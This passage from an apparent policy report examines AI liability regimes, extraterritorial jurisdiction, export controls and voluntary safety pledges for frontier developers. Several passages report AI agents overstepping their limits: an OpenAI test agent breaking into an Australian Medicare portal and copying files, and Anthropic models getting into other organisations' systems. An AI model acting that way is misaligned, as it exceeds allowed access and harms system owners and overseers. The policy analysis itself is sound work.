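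American nuclear operators have a financial reason to watch one another. After an accident at any plant, every reactor owner in the country must contribute to victims' compensation once the plant's own insurance runs out, which brings the total available to more than $16 billion. The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and usually keeps its findings private. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Frontier AI has few enough developers to form a similar pool, though OpenAI, for example, might object to paying for an accident at xAI.

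Later work has mostly refined Trout's proposal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) limits it to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that ordinary product liability does not cover. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, though it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that, for damage across borders, only governments can reliably guarantee compensation beyond what private companies can pay. It also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The nuclear conventions largely avoid such disputes because radiation can be measured and comes from a known site.

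Governments have not started negotiating an AI liability convention. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products will apply to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026, and it does not require proof of fault. But it compensates only individuals, so a government agency could not claim under it if an AI agent copied its files. It also does not require developers to carry insurance.

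### Who the operator would be

The Medicare portal breach would be an easy case for channeling, because OpenAI trained the model, ran the test and chose the task. The nuclear rules on where victims can sue would be harder to apply. Nuclear victims normally sue where the accident happened, which could be either country if an agent runs on computers in one and breaks into a system in another. If the location is uncertain, the Paris Convention sends victims to the courts of the country where the plant is, which for most AI models would be the United States. Oil-spill victims sue where the damage occurred, and that rule would suit AI better because Australia could then bring its claim in Australia.

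A treaty would also have to define what counts as damage. The agent injured nobody and destroyed no property, so Australia's main loss was the cost of investigating the breach and securing its systems. The oil convention covers reasonable measures taken after a spill to prevent further damage, and an AI convention could include similar costs. Australia could not have made a claim before September, because it did not know about the breach. Nuclear accidents and oil spills are usually obvious, but a breach by an AI agent may go unnoticed, so a liability rule for AI agents would need a reporting duty.

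The operator is harder to identify when a customer runs the agent. A bank might use OpenAI's model in software from another company, give the agent too much access and fail to supervise it. Trout would make the developer liable, because users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That gives victims a defendant with money, but leaves the bank with less reason to be careful. The Paris Convention lets the operator recover its costs if a contract expressly allows it. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could write such a clause into its terms for business customers, though a large bank might refuse to sign.

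The existing treaties differ on deliberate misuse. A shipowner is not liable if a third party intentionally caused the whole oil spill, but the Paris Convention has no such exception, so a nuclear operator must pay even after sabotage. If a criminal used an AI model to attack a hospital, the developer would owe nothing under the oil rule and would be fully liable under the nuclear one. The nuclear rule would give developers a stronger reason to block misuse, but it would also require their insurers to predict criminal behaviour.

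Channeling is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. When nuclear material leaves a plant, the sender generally remains liable until another operator takes charge of it or accepts liability in a written contract. Nobody signs such a contract to download a model. Under the same rule, a company such as DeepSeek would remain liable for every altered copy, none of which it could supervise or recall, and would probably stop publishing its models. If liability passed to whoever ran the copy, most victims would have to sue someone with no insurance and little money. Negotiators could compromise by keeping the original developer liable for dangers it could have found by testing before release, but this would bring back the arguments about fault that channeling was meant to avoid.

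### Losses too large to insure

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but not catastrophic ones. Some insurers are already reducing their cover for smaller risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

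Trout's figure of $200 billion is also 400 times the $500 million in private insurance that an American nuclear plant must hold. Insurers know roughly how a reactor fails and how far the damage spreads, but they have no comparable record for AI. A single flaw in a widely used model could also cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, the kind of risk that insurers try hardest to avoid. Compulsory insurance would probably start with a fairly low limit and need a government guarantee above it. The guarantee would repeat the subsidy problem unless the government charged for it.

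Liability is least effective against the worst outcomes that AI researchers worry about. If an AI system contributed to millions of deaths, no company or insurer could pay the damages, and perhaps no court could order them to, so the threat of a claim would hardly deter a developer.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the risk it took. This would work only if small accidents tend to come before large ones and resemble them. In a companion paper, Trout suggested charging developers in advance. A government would indemnify them against uninsurable losses and base each developer's fee on experts' estimates of the danger. Some of the money would go to safety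 research.

Both ideas make the developer pay for a remote catastrophe before it happens, but both require someone to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. AI researchers disagree so widely that their estimates would vary greatly, and a developer could reasonably contest any fee based on them. The fee would also not stop a company willing to pay it. If governments think a particular kind of training could kill millions of people, a ban like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, with inspections before the training starts, would be a more direct response.

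## Rules that follow a company abroad: bribery, the EU AI Act and US export controls

A ban on dangerous training would have to reach companies that operate in several countries. A developer might have its headquarters in California, a sales company in Dublin, rented computers in Norway and users in Brazil, and all four governments could claim some right to regulate it. Governments have argued about such claims for a century, mostly over shipping, cartels, bribery and trade.

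### Four grounds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules, judge cases and enforce the results, and it is extraterritorial when applied to conduct outside the state's territory. A state has much more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in 1927, after the French steamer Lotus hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. The court allowed Turkey to prosecute the French officer on watch, who had since come ashore in Constantinople, because the collision took effect on a Turkish ship. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Australian police therefore cannot search OpenAI's offices in San Francisco without US permission, even if Australian law authorises the search.

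States usually justify a rule about foreign conduct on one of four grounds. The first is territory, which covers acts that begin or end in the country as well as those wholly inside it. A state can also regulate its nationals, including companies registered under its law, wherever they act. Under the effects principle, it can regulate foreigners whose conduct abroad has substantial effects at home. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US competition law to a cartel of foreign aluminium producers because the cartel had meant to affect imports into the United States and had done so. Finally, the protective principle covers foreign threats to the state's security or basic functions, such as forging its currency.

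The grounds often overlap. Australia could claim jurisdiction over the Medicare breach because the portal was Australian, and the United States could because OpenAI is American. The effects principle causes the most disputes, since any large business affects many countries.

Nationality is a limited basis for regulating a corporate group, because the law treats a parent company and the subsidiaries it owns or controls as separate legal persons, each with its own property, debts and nationality. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium bring a claim over Spain's treatment of a company that supplied electricity in Spain. Most of the shareholders were Belgian, but the company was Canadian because it had been created under Canadian law. By the same reasoning, an Irish subsidiary of an American developer is Irish, and the United States cannot regulate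 it simply as an American national.

Courts can hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's actions in cases of fraud, and they sometimes hold a parent responsible for its own part in what a subsidiary did. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, because Vedanta had arguably taken on responsibility for environmental standards at the mine. A government can also directly regulate a parent company in its territory, which has been the most effective method against bribery.

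### The Anti-Bribery Convention

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 banned American companies from bribing foreign officials. The government enforced the law weakly for two decades, partly because companies complained that their foreign competitors could still pay bribes. Germany, for example, let firms deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. The United States pressed other exporting countries to accept similar rules through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. American prosecutors became much more active after those countries agreed.

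The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) covers only the person who pays. Under Article 1, each party must make it a crime to offer, promise or give an undue advantage to a foreign official, directly or through an intermediary, in order to win business or another improper advantage. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) state that this is an offence even if local officials tolerate bribes or the company made the best bid. Under the commentaries, the offence does not include small "facilitation" payments made to get routine services such as permits.

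Article 2 requires each party to make companies liable for foreign bribery, in accordance with its own legal principles. Some countries, including Germany, do not recognise corporate crime, so Article 3 lets them use non-criminal penalties as long as these are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Under Article 4, each party must claim jurisdiction if any part of the offence takes place on its territory. The commentaries advise reading this broadly, so that the bribe needs little physical connection to the country. A state that prosecutes its nationals for other crimes committed abroad must do the same for foreign bribery.

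None of these articles expressly makes a parent liable for its foreign subsidiary's bribes. Article 8 fills part of the gap by requiring parties to punish companies that hide bribes in their accounts. According to the commentaries, a company will generally commit the accounting offence in its home country, even if it paid the bribe elsewhere.

In the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, officials from other countries examine each party's laws and cases, then publish a report with recommendations. The country under review cannot veto the findings. The Working Group cannot fine a government or open a case against a company.

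### How prosecutors reached Siemens

The case of Siemens, the German engineering company, shows how several grounds of jurisdiction can work together. Munich prosecutors searched its offices in 2006, and the company then reported possible offences to the American authorities. The United States had jurisdiction over the parent because Siemens had listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in March 2001. The SEC (2008), the American stock market regulator, alleged that Siemens made at least 4,283 payments, totalling about $1.4 billion, to bribe officials in return for business around the world. Criminal prosecutors were more cautious, saying that $805.5 million went at least partly towards corrupt payments and that another $554.5 million had no known purpose (Department of Justice, *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty*, 2008).

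The parent pleaded guilty to breaking American rules on company accounts and internal controls. Subsidiaries in Argentina, Bangladesh and Venezuela pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The Argentine company paid officials about $31 million in connection with a $1 billion national identity card project, and its false records became part of the parent's accounts. Some of the money from the Bangladeshi and Venezuelan schemes passed through American bank accounts.

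Siemens paid $450 million in criminal fines in the United States and gave up $350 million in profits to the SEC. It also paid €395 million in Munich, where it had earlier settled for €201 million, bringing the total to more than $1.6 billion. The SEC left out profits that Munich had already counted. The Department of Justice said the convention's rules on legal assistance made it possible to share evidence.

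The case was favourable to prosecutors because both governments wanted to act and Siemens could not easily abandon either market. According to Anticor.world (2026), the OECD has since analysed 31 other cases in which countries coordinated their action against a company.

### Uneven enforcement and the American pause

By the end of 2024, the convention's 46 parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). Sixteen parties had not reported a single conviction or sanction of any kind. The evaluations suggest that weak enforcement explains much of the difference, though companies from those countries may also pay fewer bribes. The news agency Belga reported that Belgium had convicted five people since 2013 and sanctioned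 no companies. Spain had fully carried out only 15 of the 70 recommendations it had received, according to the National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). China and India, which have many companies competing for foreign contracts, have not joined the convention.

The United States had long been the most active enforcer, but in February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling prosecutors to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days unless the attorney general made an exception (*Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement*, Federal Register, 2025). He argued that the law harmed American competitiveness and therefore national security. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, replied that these reasons contravene Article 5 of the convention, which bars considerations of national economic interest from influencing prosecutions.

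The pause ended early, on 9 June, when the Department of Justice issued its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). Prosecutors must now consider whether a bribe helped drug cartels, threatened national security or caused identifiable American companies to lose business, and whether another country is able and willing to prosecute. The department denied that it would select cases by nationality. The commentaries on Article 5 accept that prosecutors have discretion but require them to use it for professional reasons. Giving priority to bribes that hurt American firms is hard to separate from the national economic interest.

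By the end of the review, the department had closed about half of its active FCPA investigations, according to Just Security. It brought seven cases in 2025, the lowest total since the law firm WilmerHale began counting in 2010, and only two were against companies, according to the firm's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026). Enforcement has not stopped, and the law firm Pillsbury described a settlement with the telephone company Comcel and its parent, Millicom, as the first major one after the pause. But by July 2026 the SEC had brought no new FCPA case that year, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

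Mondaq's *US Halt on Foreign Anti-Corruption Enforcement Prompts New European Taskforce* reported that British, French and Swiss prosecutors formed a taskforce in March 2025 to cooperate on corruption cases. They can pursue some American companies under their own laws. Britain's Bribery Act, for instance, applies to any company that does part of its business in Britain and fails to prevent people acting for it from paying bribes. A government in an AI treaty could also cut enforcement sharply without repealing any law, and the other parties would need their own legal grounds to act against its developers.

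### The EU AI Act outside the Union

The European Union relies mainly on developers' wish to sell in its market to bind foreign developers. Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act also applies to companies outside the Union if people use their system's output inside it. If a bank in Paris hired an Indian firm to rank job applicants with AI, the Act would cover the firm even though its software ran in India.

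A developer cannot escape the EU AI Act by training its models outside Europe, but it can avoid much of the Act by not selling there. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Giving an agent access to live European websites during a test might count as real-world testing.

Before a foreign developer sells a general-purpose model in the Union, it must appoint an authorised representative there. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative thinks the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The representative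 gives officials a contact inside the Union, but the fines fall on the developer.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It does not appear to have fined any developer from outside Europe in the first four months.

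European privacy law has a similar reach and a longer record. When Italy's data-protection authority questioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025 the authority nevertheless ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores.

Collecting fines abroad is harder. The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024 for building a database from people's photographs. France, Italy and Greece had each already fined it €20 million. Clearview has no office in the Union and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It may be right in practice, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. OpenAI and Google are more exposed because they have subsidiaries and many paying customers in Europe.

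A developer that dislikes the rules can also withhold its product. In 2024 Meta kept its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU's influence over foreign developers comes mostly from its power to exclude their products, but Europeans are also worse off when a company leaves.

### American controls on chips and models

American export rules cover products and technology, and can still apply when these move from one foreign country to another. Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory abroad may need an American licence to sell chips made with American equipment or software. In 2020 the US government used this rule to stop foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC ended its shipments that September. In 2022 the government extended the rule to advanced AI chips bound for China.

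The foreign direct product rule does not fit neatly under any of the four grounds, since neither a Taiwanese factory nor a Chinese buyer is American. The United States justifies it as a security measure, which brings it closest to the protective principle. Chipmakers comply largely because they fear losing access to the American equipment they need.

Export law also applies inside the United States, where sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The Biden administration planned general controls on the most advanced AI models, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind them. Therefore, no general licensing rule covered models like Anthropic's when the government acted against the company in June 2026.

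Anthropic received the order on Friday 12 June, the week it released Fable 5 to the public. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the order covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic replied that officials had described to it only one way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models also had the abilities this revealed. It disagreed with the order but switched off both Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5 for everyone.

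The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That act lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such notices to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic's dispute with the government concerned software flaws, so it is not obvious how the weapons provision applied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

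On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Foreign customers had no part in the decision, and some Americans regained access before them. The British government's AI safety body had helped to test Fable 5 before its release, but the order's wording still covered the body's non-American staff. Also in June, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited the model to vetted partners.

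The order showed foreign governments how much they depend on American decisions. None of them could have kept Fable 5 running, though any could have restricted it at home. A treaty could require a host government to warn other governments before it withdraws a widely used model and to explain why, with an exception for emergencies.

### When two governments give opposite orders

The June order ended about a month before the Commission gained its power to evaluate models. If Washington issued a similar order now and the Commission demanded access to Fable 5, Anthropic could not obey both, because most of the Commission's staff are foreign nationals. The company could take the model off the European market, but that might not end an inquiry into earlier sales.

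European governments faced a similar conflict in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan tried to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. He extended American export controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology. Britain and France ordered companies to deliver their equipment anyway. A Dutch court ordered Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American group, to honour its contract, and held that the United States could not treat it as an American national. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

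Some countries have since passed or strengthened blocking laws, which forbid their companies to obey certain foreign rules. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in 2018 after Trump renewed sanctions on Iran. China issued its own blocking rules in 2021. These laws leave the foreign penalties in place, so a company can be punished whichever rules it follows. The French oil company Total left an Iranian gas project in 2018 despite the EU statute, because it could not risk losing access to American banks. An AI developer that depended on American chips would probably follow the American rules too.

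The United States also objects when other governments apply their rules to American companies. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American technology firms. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. The complaint concerned online content, not the AI Act, but it suggests how Washington might respond to a large fine under that law. The American position is not very consistent, since the June order applied to people in every country.

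### What a treaty could settle

The Anti-Bribery Convention has the simplest solution to overlapping jurisdiction. When several parties have jurisdiction over the same bribe, Article 4 requires them to consult about who should prosecute if any one of them asks, but they do not have to agree. This has worked reasonably well for crimes already committed, when there is time to negotiate. It would help less with a training run in progress, so an AI treaty would need to name one lead regulator in advance and give the others a right to its test results. If every party accepted those results, a developer would not have to repeat the same tests in each country.

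The parent company's home state is the natural lead regulator. The treaty could require each party to make parent companies on its territory apply the safety rules to every company they control. An American parent would then break American law if its Norwegian subsidiary ran a forbidden training run. The United States would not need to claim that the subsidiary was American, which would avoid the objection in the Sensor case. Norway could still enforce stricter rules at home. A developer might move its headquarters, as a seabed miner turned to a different state, unless the state where its managers actually worked had the same duty.

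The global minimum tax shows how other countries can step in when a home state does nothing. Under the plan that more than 130 governments agreed to in 2021, large multinational groups pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in each country. If a subsidiary pays less, the parent's country can collect the difference. If the parent's country does not, other countries where the group operates can. An AI treaty could similarly let the countries where a developer sells its models demand tests that its home state has failed to require.

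American resistance weakened the tax plan. After Congress considered retaliatory taxes in 2025, governments agreed in January 2026 to exempt groups with American parents from both of its cross-border rules, though countries can still tax the profits those groups earn within their borders. The United States would probably seek a similar exemption from an AI treaty. The tax exemption left many companies covered, but an AI exemption would exclude most of the leading frontier developers outside China.

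## Pledges signed by governments and companies: from the Christchurch Call to the 2026 Paris Call

When a government refuses to join an AI treaty or wins an exemption from it, its companies can usually still make their own promises. Since 2018, governments and companies have signed several hybrid pledges, which are non-binding texts that set commitments for both. The Christchurch Call on terrorist content online has the most useful record, because its signatories have had to act on it in emergencies.

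### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, according to Facebook, but users then uploaded copies faster than anyone could remove them. Facebook took down 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, about 300,000 of which had got past its filters. Many people had edited the video, and Facebook eventually found more than 800 versions.

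Two months later, on 15 May, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and President Macron launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Seventeen countries and the European Commission backed it immediately, along with Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube. The Trump administration declined, citing free speech, but the United States joined under President Biden in 2021. More than 50 governments now support it.

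Governments promised to enforce their laws against terrorist content in a way that respects human rights, to tackle the causes of extremism, and to consider further measures such as industry standards or regulation. The companies' promises were more specific. They promised to prevent uploads of terrorist content, remove such content, enforce their own terms of service, reduce the particular risks of livestreaming, report publicly on their work, and review algorithms that might lead users to terrorist content. Both sides agreed to work out how to respond together after an attack.

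The companies already had an organisation that could do some of this, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had set it up in 2017, mainly to share "hashes", digital fingerprints that let one company recognise a file another has already removed. In September 2019 they announced that they would turn it into an independent body with its own staff. The forum also adopted a crisis protocol, under which it alerts its members when an attacker's video starts to spread, they add hashes of the video to the shared database, and the forum keeps governments informed. It first used the protocol in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

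A harder test came on 14 May 2022, when a gunman who had named the Christchurch killer as an inspiration murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, which Amazon owns. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first shots, whereas in 2019 Facebook received its first user report 12 minutes after the Christchurch broadcast ended. The forum activated its protocol the same day, but somebody had already recorded the video. One copy on Streamable, a smaller site, drew more than three million views before it was removed, and people shared links to it on Facebook and Twitter. New York's attorney general investigated the platforms' responses and found them uneven. Much of the early sharing had happened on 4chan, a message board that had never signed the Call.

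The Call probably deserves some credit for the faster response, since it pushed the companies to build the protocol and gave them a reason to practise, though Twitch's speed may owe more to its own engineers. The other promises are harder to judge because the Call gave nobody the job of auditing its supporters. New Zealand and France ran a consultation before the 2021 anniversary summit, but it relied heavily on what governments and companies reported about themselves. Human Rights Watch and other groups complained in 2020 that outsiders could not inspect the forum's database, so nobody could tell how much lawful material the companies were blocking with it. Companies were also slow to let outsiders study how their algorithms recommend content.

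In 2024 the governments of New Zealand and France handed much of the Call's coordination to a new non-profit, the Christchurch Call Foundation, which can raise money from donors. This made the work less dependent on New Zealand's budget but gave the foundation no power over the companies.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The two governments announced the commitments but took on no duties under them, so this was a company pledge with official backing rather than a hybrid pledge. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

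Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless it could reduce them enough. It also promised to explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy any model for which it could not do so. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks describing all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

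By 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, according to METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, IBM and Samsung were among those that had not. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and it covered future models but not the ones the company was already selling. It published a final version that August.

In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French organisation, scored the quality of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best part of every framework would have scored 52 per cent. The criteria are demanding, and a framework for a new technology was unlikely to match one for aircraft, but the gap is large.

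Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept the promise not to deploy, because the company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether its safeguards are good enough and can revise the framework afterwards. Disputes have therefore mostly been about disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published a safety report on the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and the commitments did not say who should decide such disputes.

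### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its text runs to one page, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories describe four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

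- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

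The concern with hacking arose because Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in testing.

The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign takeovers for security risks, argued that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a pledge worded that way. The companies use "will" only in their promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they are also planning a standards body for this work.

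The wording is slightly stronger than this criticism suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing passage in which the signatories say each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But it is unclear what "this" would rule out. Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a consultant to review one of its controls for a week and call it an independent assessment.

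The accord also has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, which nonetheless describes the outside audits as a significant idea. American companies already have a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Congress made the accounting controls enforceable in 2002, after the Enron scandal. A public board now inspects the auditors of listed companies, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

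Londono (2026) defended the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Companies' record on earlier voluntary commitments gives some reason for doubt. The Biden White House obtained commitments in 2023 that were more detailed than the accord. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on how well they had kept them. The average was 53 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest.

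### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting followed talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which shares only a host with the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace.

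The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories "commit" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others, which matters if anyone later tries to hold them to the text.

| Who | Commitments | Weaker statements |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation | Recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders |
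| Developers | Disclose what their models can do, their limits and known risks; support evaluation by qualified independent experts where appropriate; build mechanisms to shut down a model's operations within their control; work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | Acknowledge the risk when people remove a model's safeguards; recognise the importance of constant risk management, monitoring, internal attack tests and protection for their own researchers |
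| Both, with researchers | Develop a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; share information and early warnings | Recognise the value of better incident reporting; consider whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |

Press summaries made some of this sound firmer than it was. ABC Color, for instance, reported that policymakers had committed to clarifying responsibility for large-scale harm, but they had only recognised the need for laws that do so.

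The shutdown promise is probably the most useful of the developers' commitments. It covers training and internal use, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts most research on unreleased systems. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was in an internal test, so the promise would have applied to it. The promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. The developers' promise to support outside evaluation is much weaker. It is limited to what is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives evaluators little access could argue that it has kept its promise.

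The joint commitment to comply with national safety standards also involves official oversight and independent evaluation, but its strictness depends on national law. French authorities can point OpenAI to the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the federal process for risky models is voluntary, so there may be very little for the company to comply with.

Signatories of the Paris Call recognise the value of sharing "timely information" about serious cyber and AI control failures, but they set no deadline. OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach four weeks before it emailed the Australian government, and it is not clear that this delay would have violated the Paris Call.

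### Who signed, and who did not

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It includes no civil society groups and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation.

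Canada noted that the declaration was still open and that it was updating the page, which probably explains the three extra governments. Both lists nonetheless give 9 November as the date of every signature. The text also varies slightly. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and "verification", which the Canadian page omits.

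On the Dutch list, every government whose leader took part has signed except the United States, which sent Treasury Secretary Bessent to the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. The European Union is on neither list, although its AI Act regulates more frontier developers than any other binding law outside China. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted at the time that France had not joined the September leaders' call for an international institution.

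Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, which the US president sponsored and which involved no foreign government, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Companies can therefore choose which promises to make, and to whom. No Chinese developer signed either document, although Zhipu AI had made the Seoul commitments.

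The governments that signed also do not agree on how to supervise developers. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain wants to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

### How a pledge can become enforceable

A company that breaks a public pledge may violate domestic law even though the pledge is not a treaty. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it treats some broken promises as deception.

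The clearest precedent is a data privacy agreement between the United States and the EU. European law restricts the transfer of Europeans' personal data to other countries, so in 2000 the two governments agreed on privacy principles that American companies could choose to follow. If a company announced that it followed the principles and then did not, the FTC could take it to court, and the FTC brought dozens of cases under this arrangement and its successor. The EU's highest court struck down the first version in 2015 and the second in 2020, largely because of surveillance by the American government. A third version has operated since 2023. AI companies could make a similar public declaration about safety testing, which their home regulator would enforce for the benefit of people abroad. The regulator would have to be willing to enforce it, and American enforcement of the bribery law shows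 how quickly that willingness can change.

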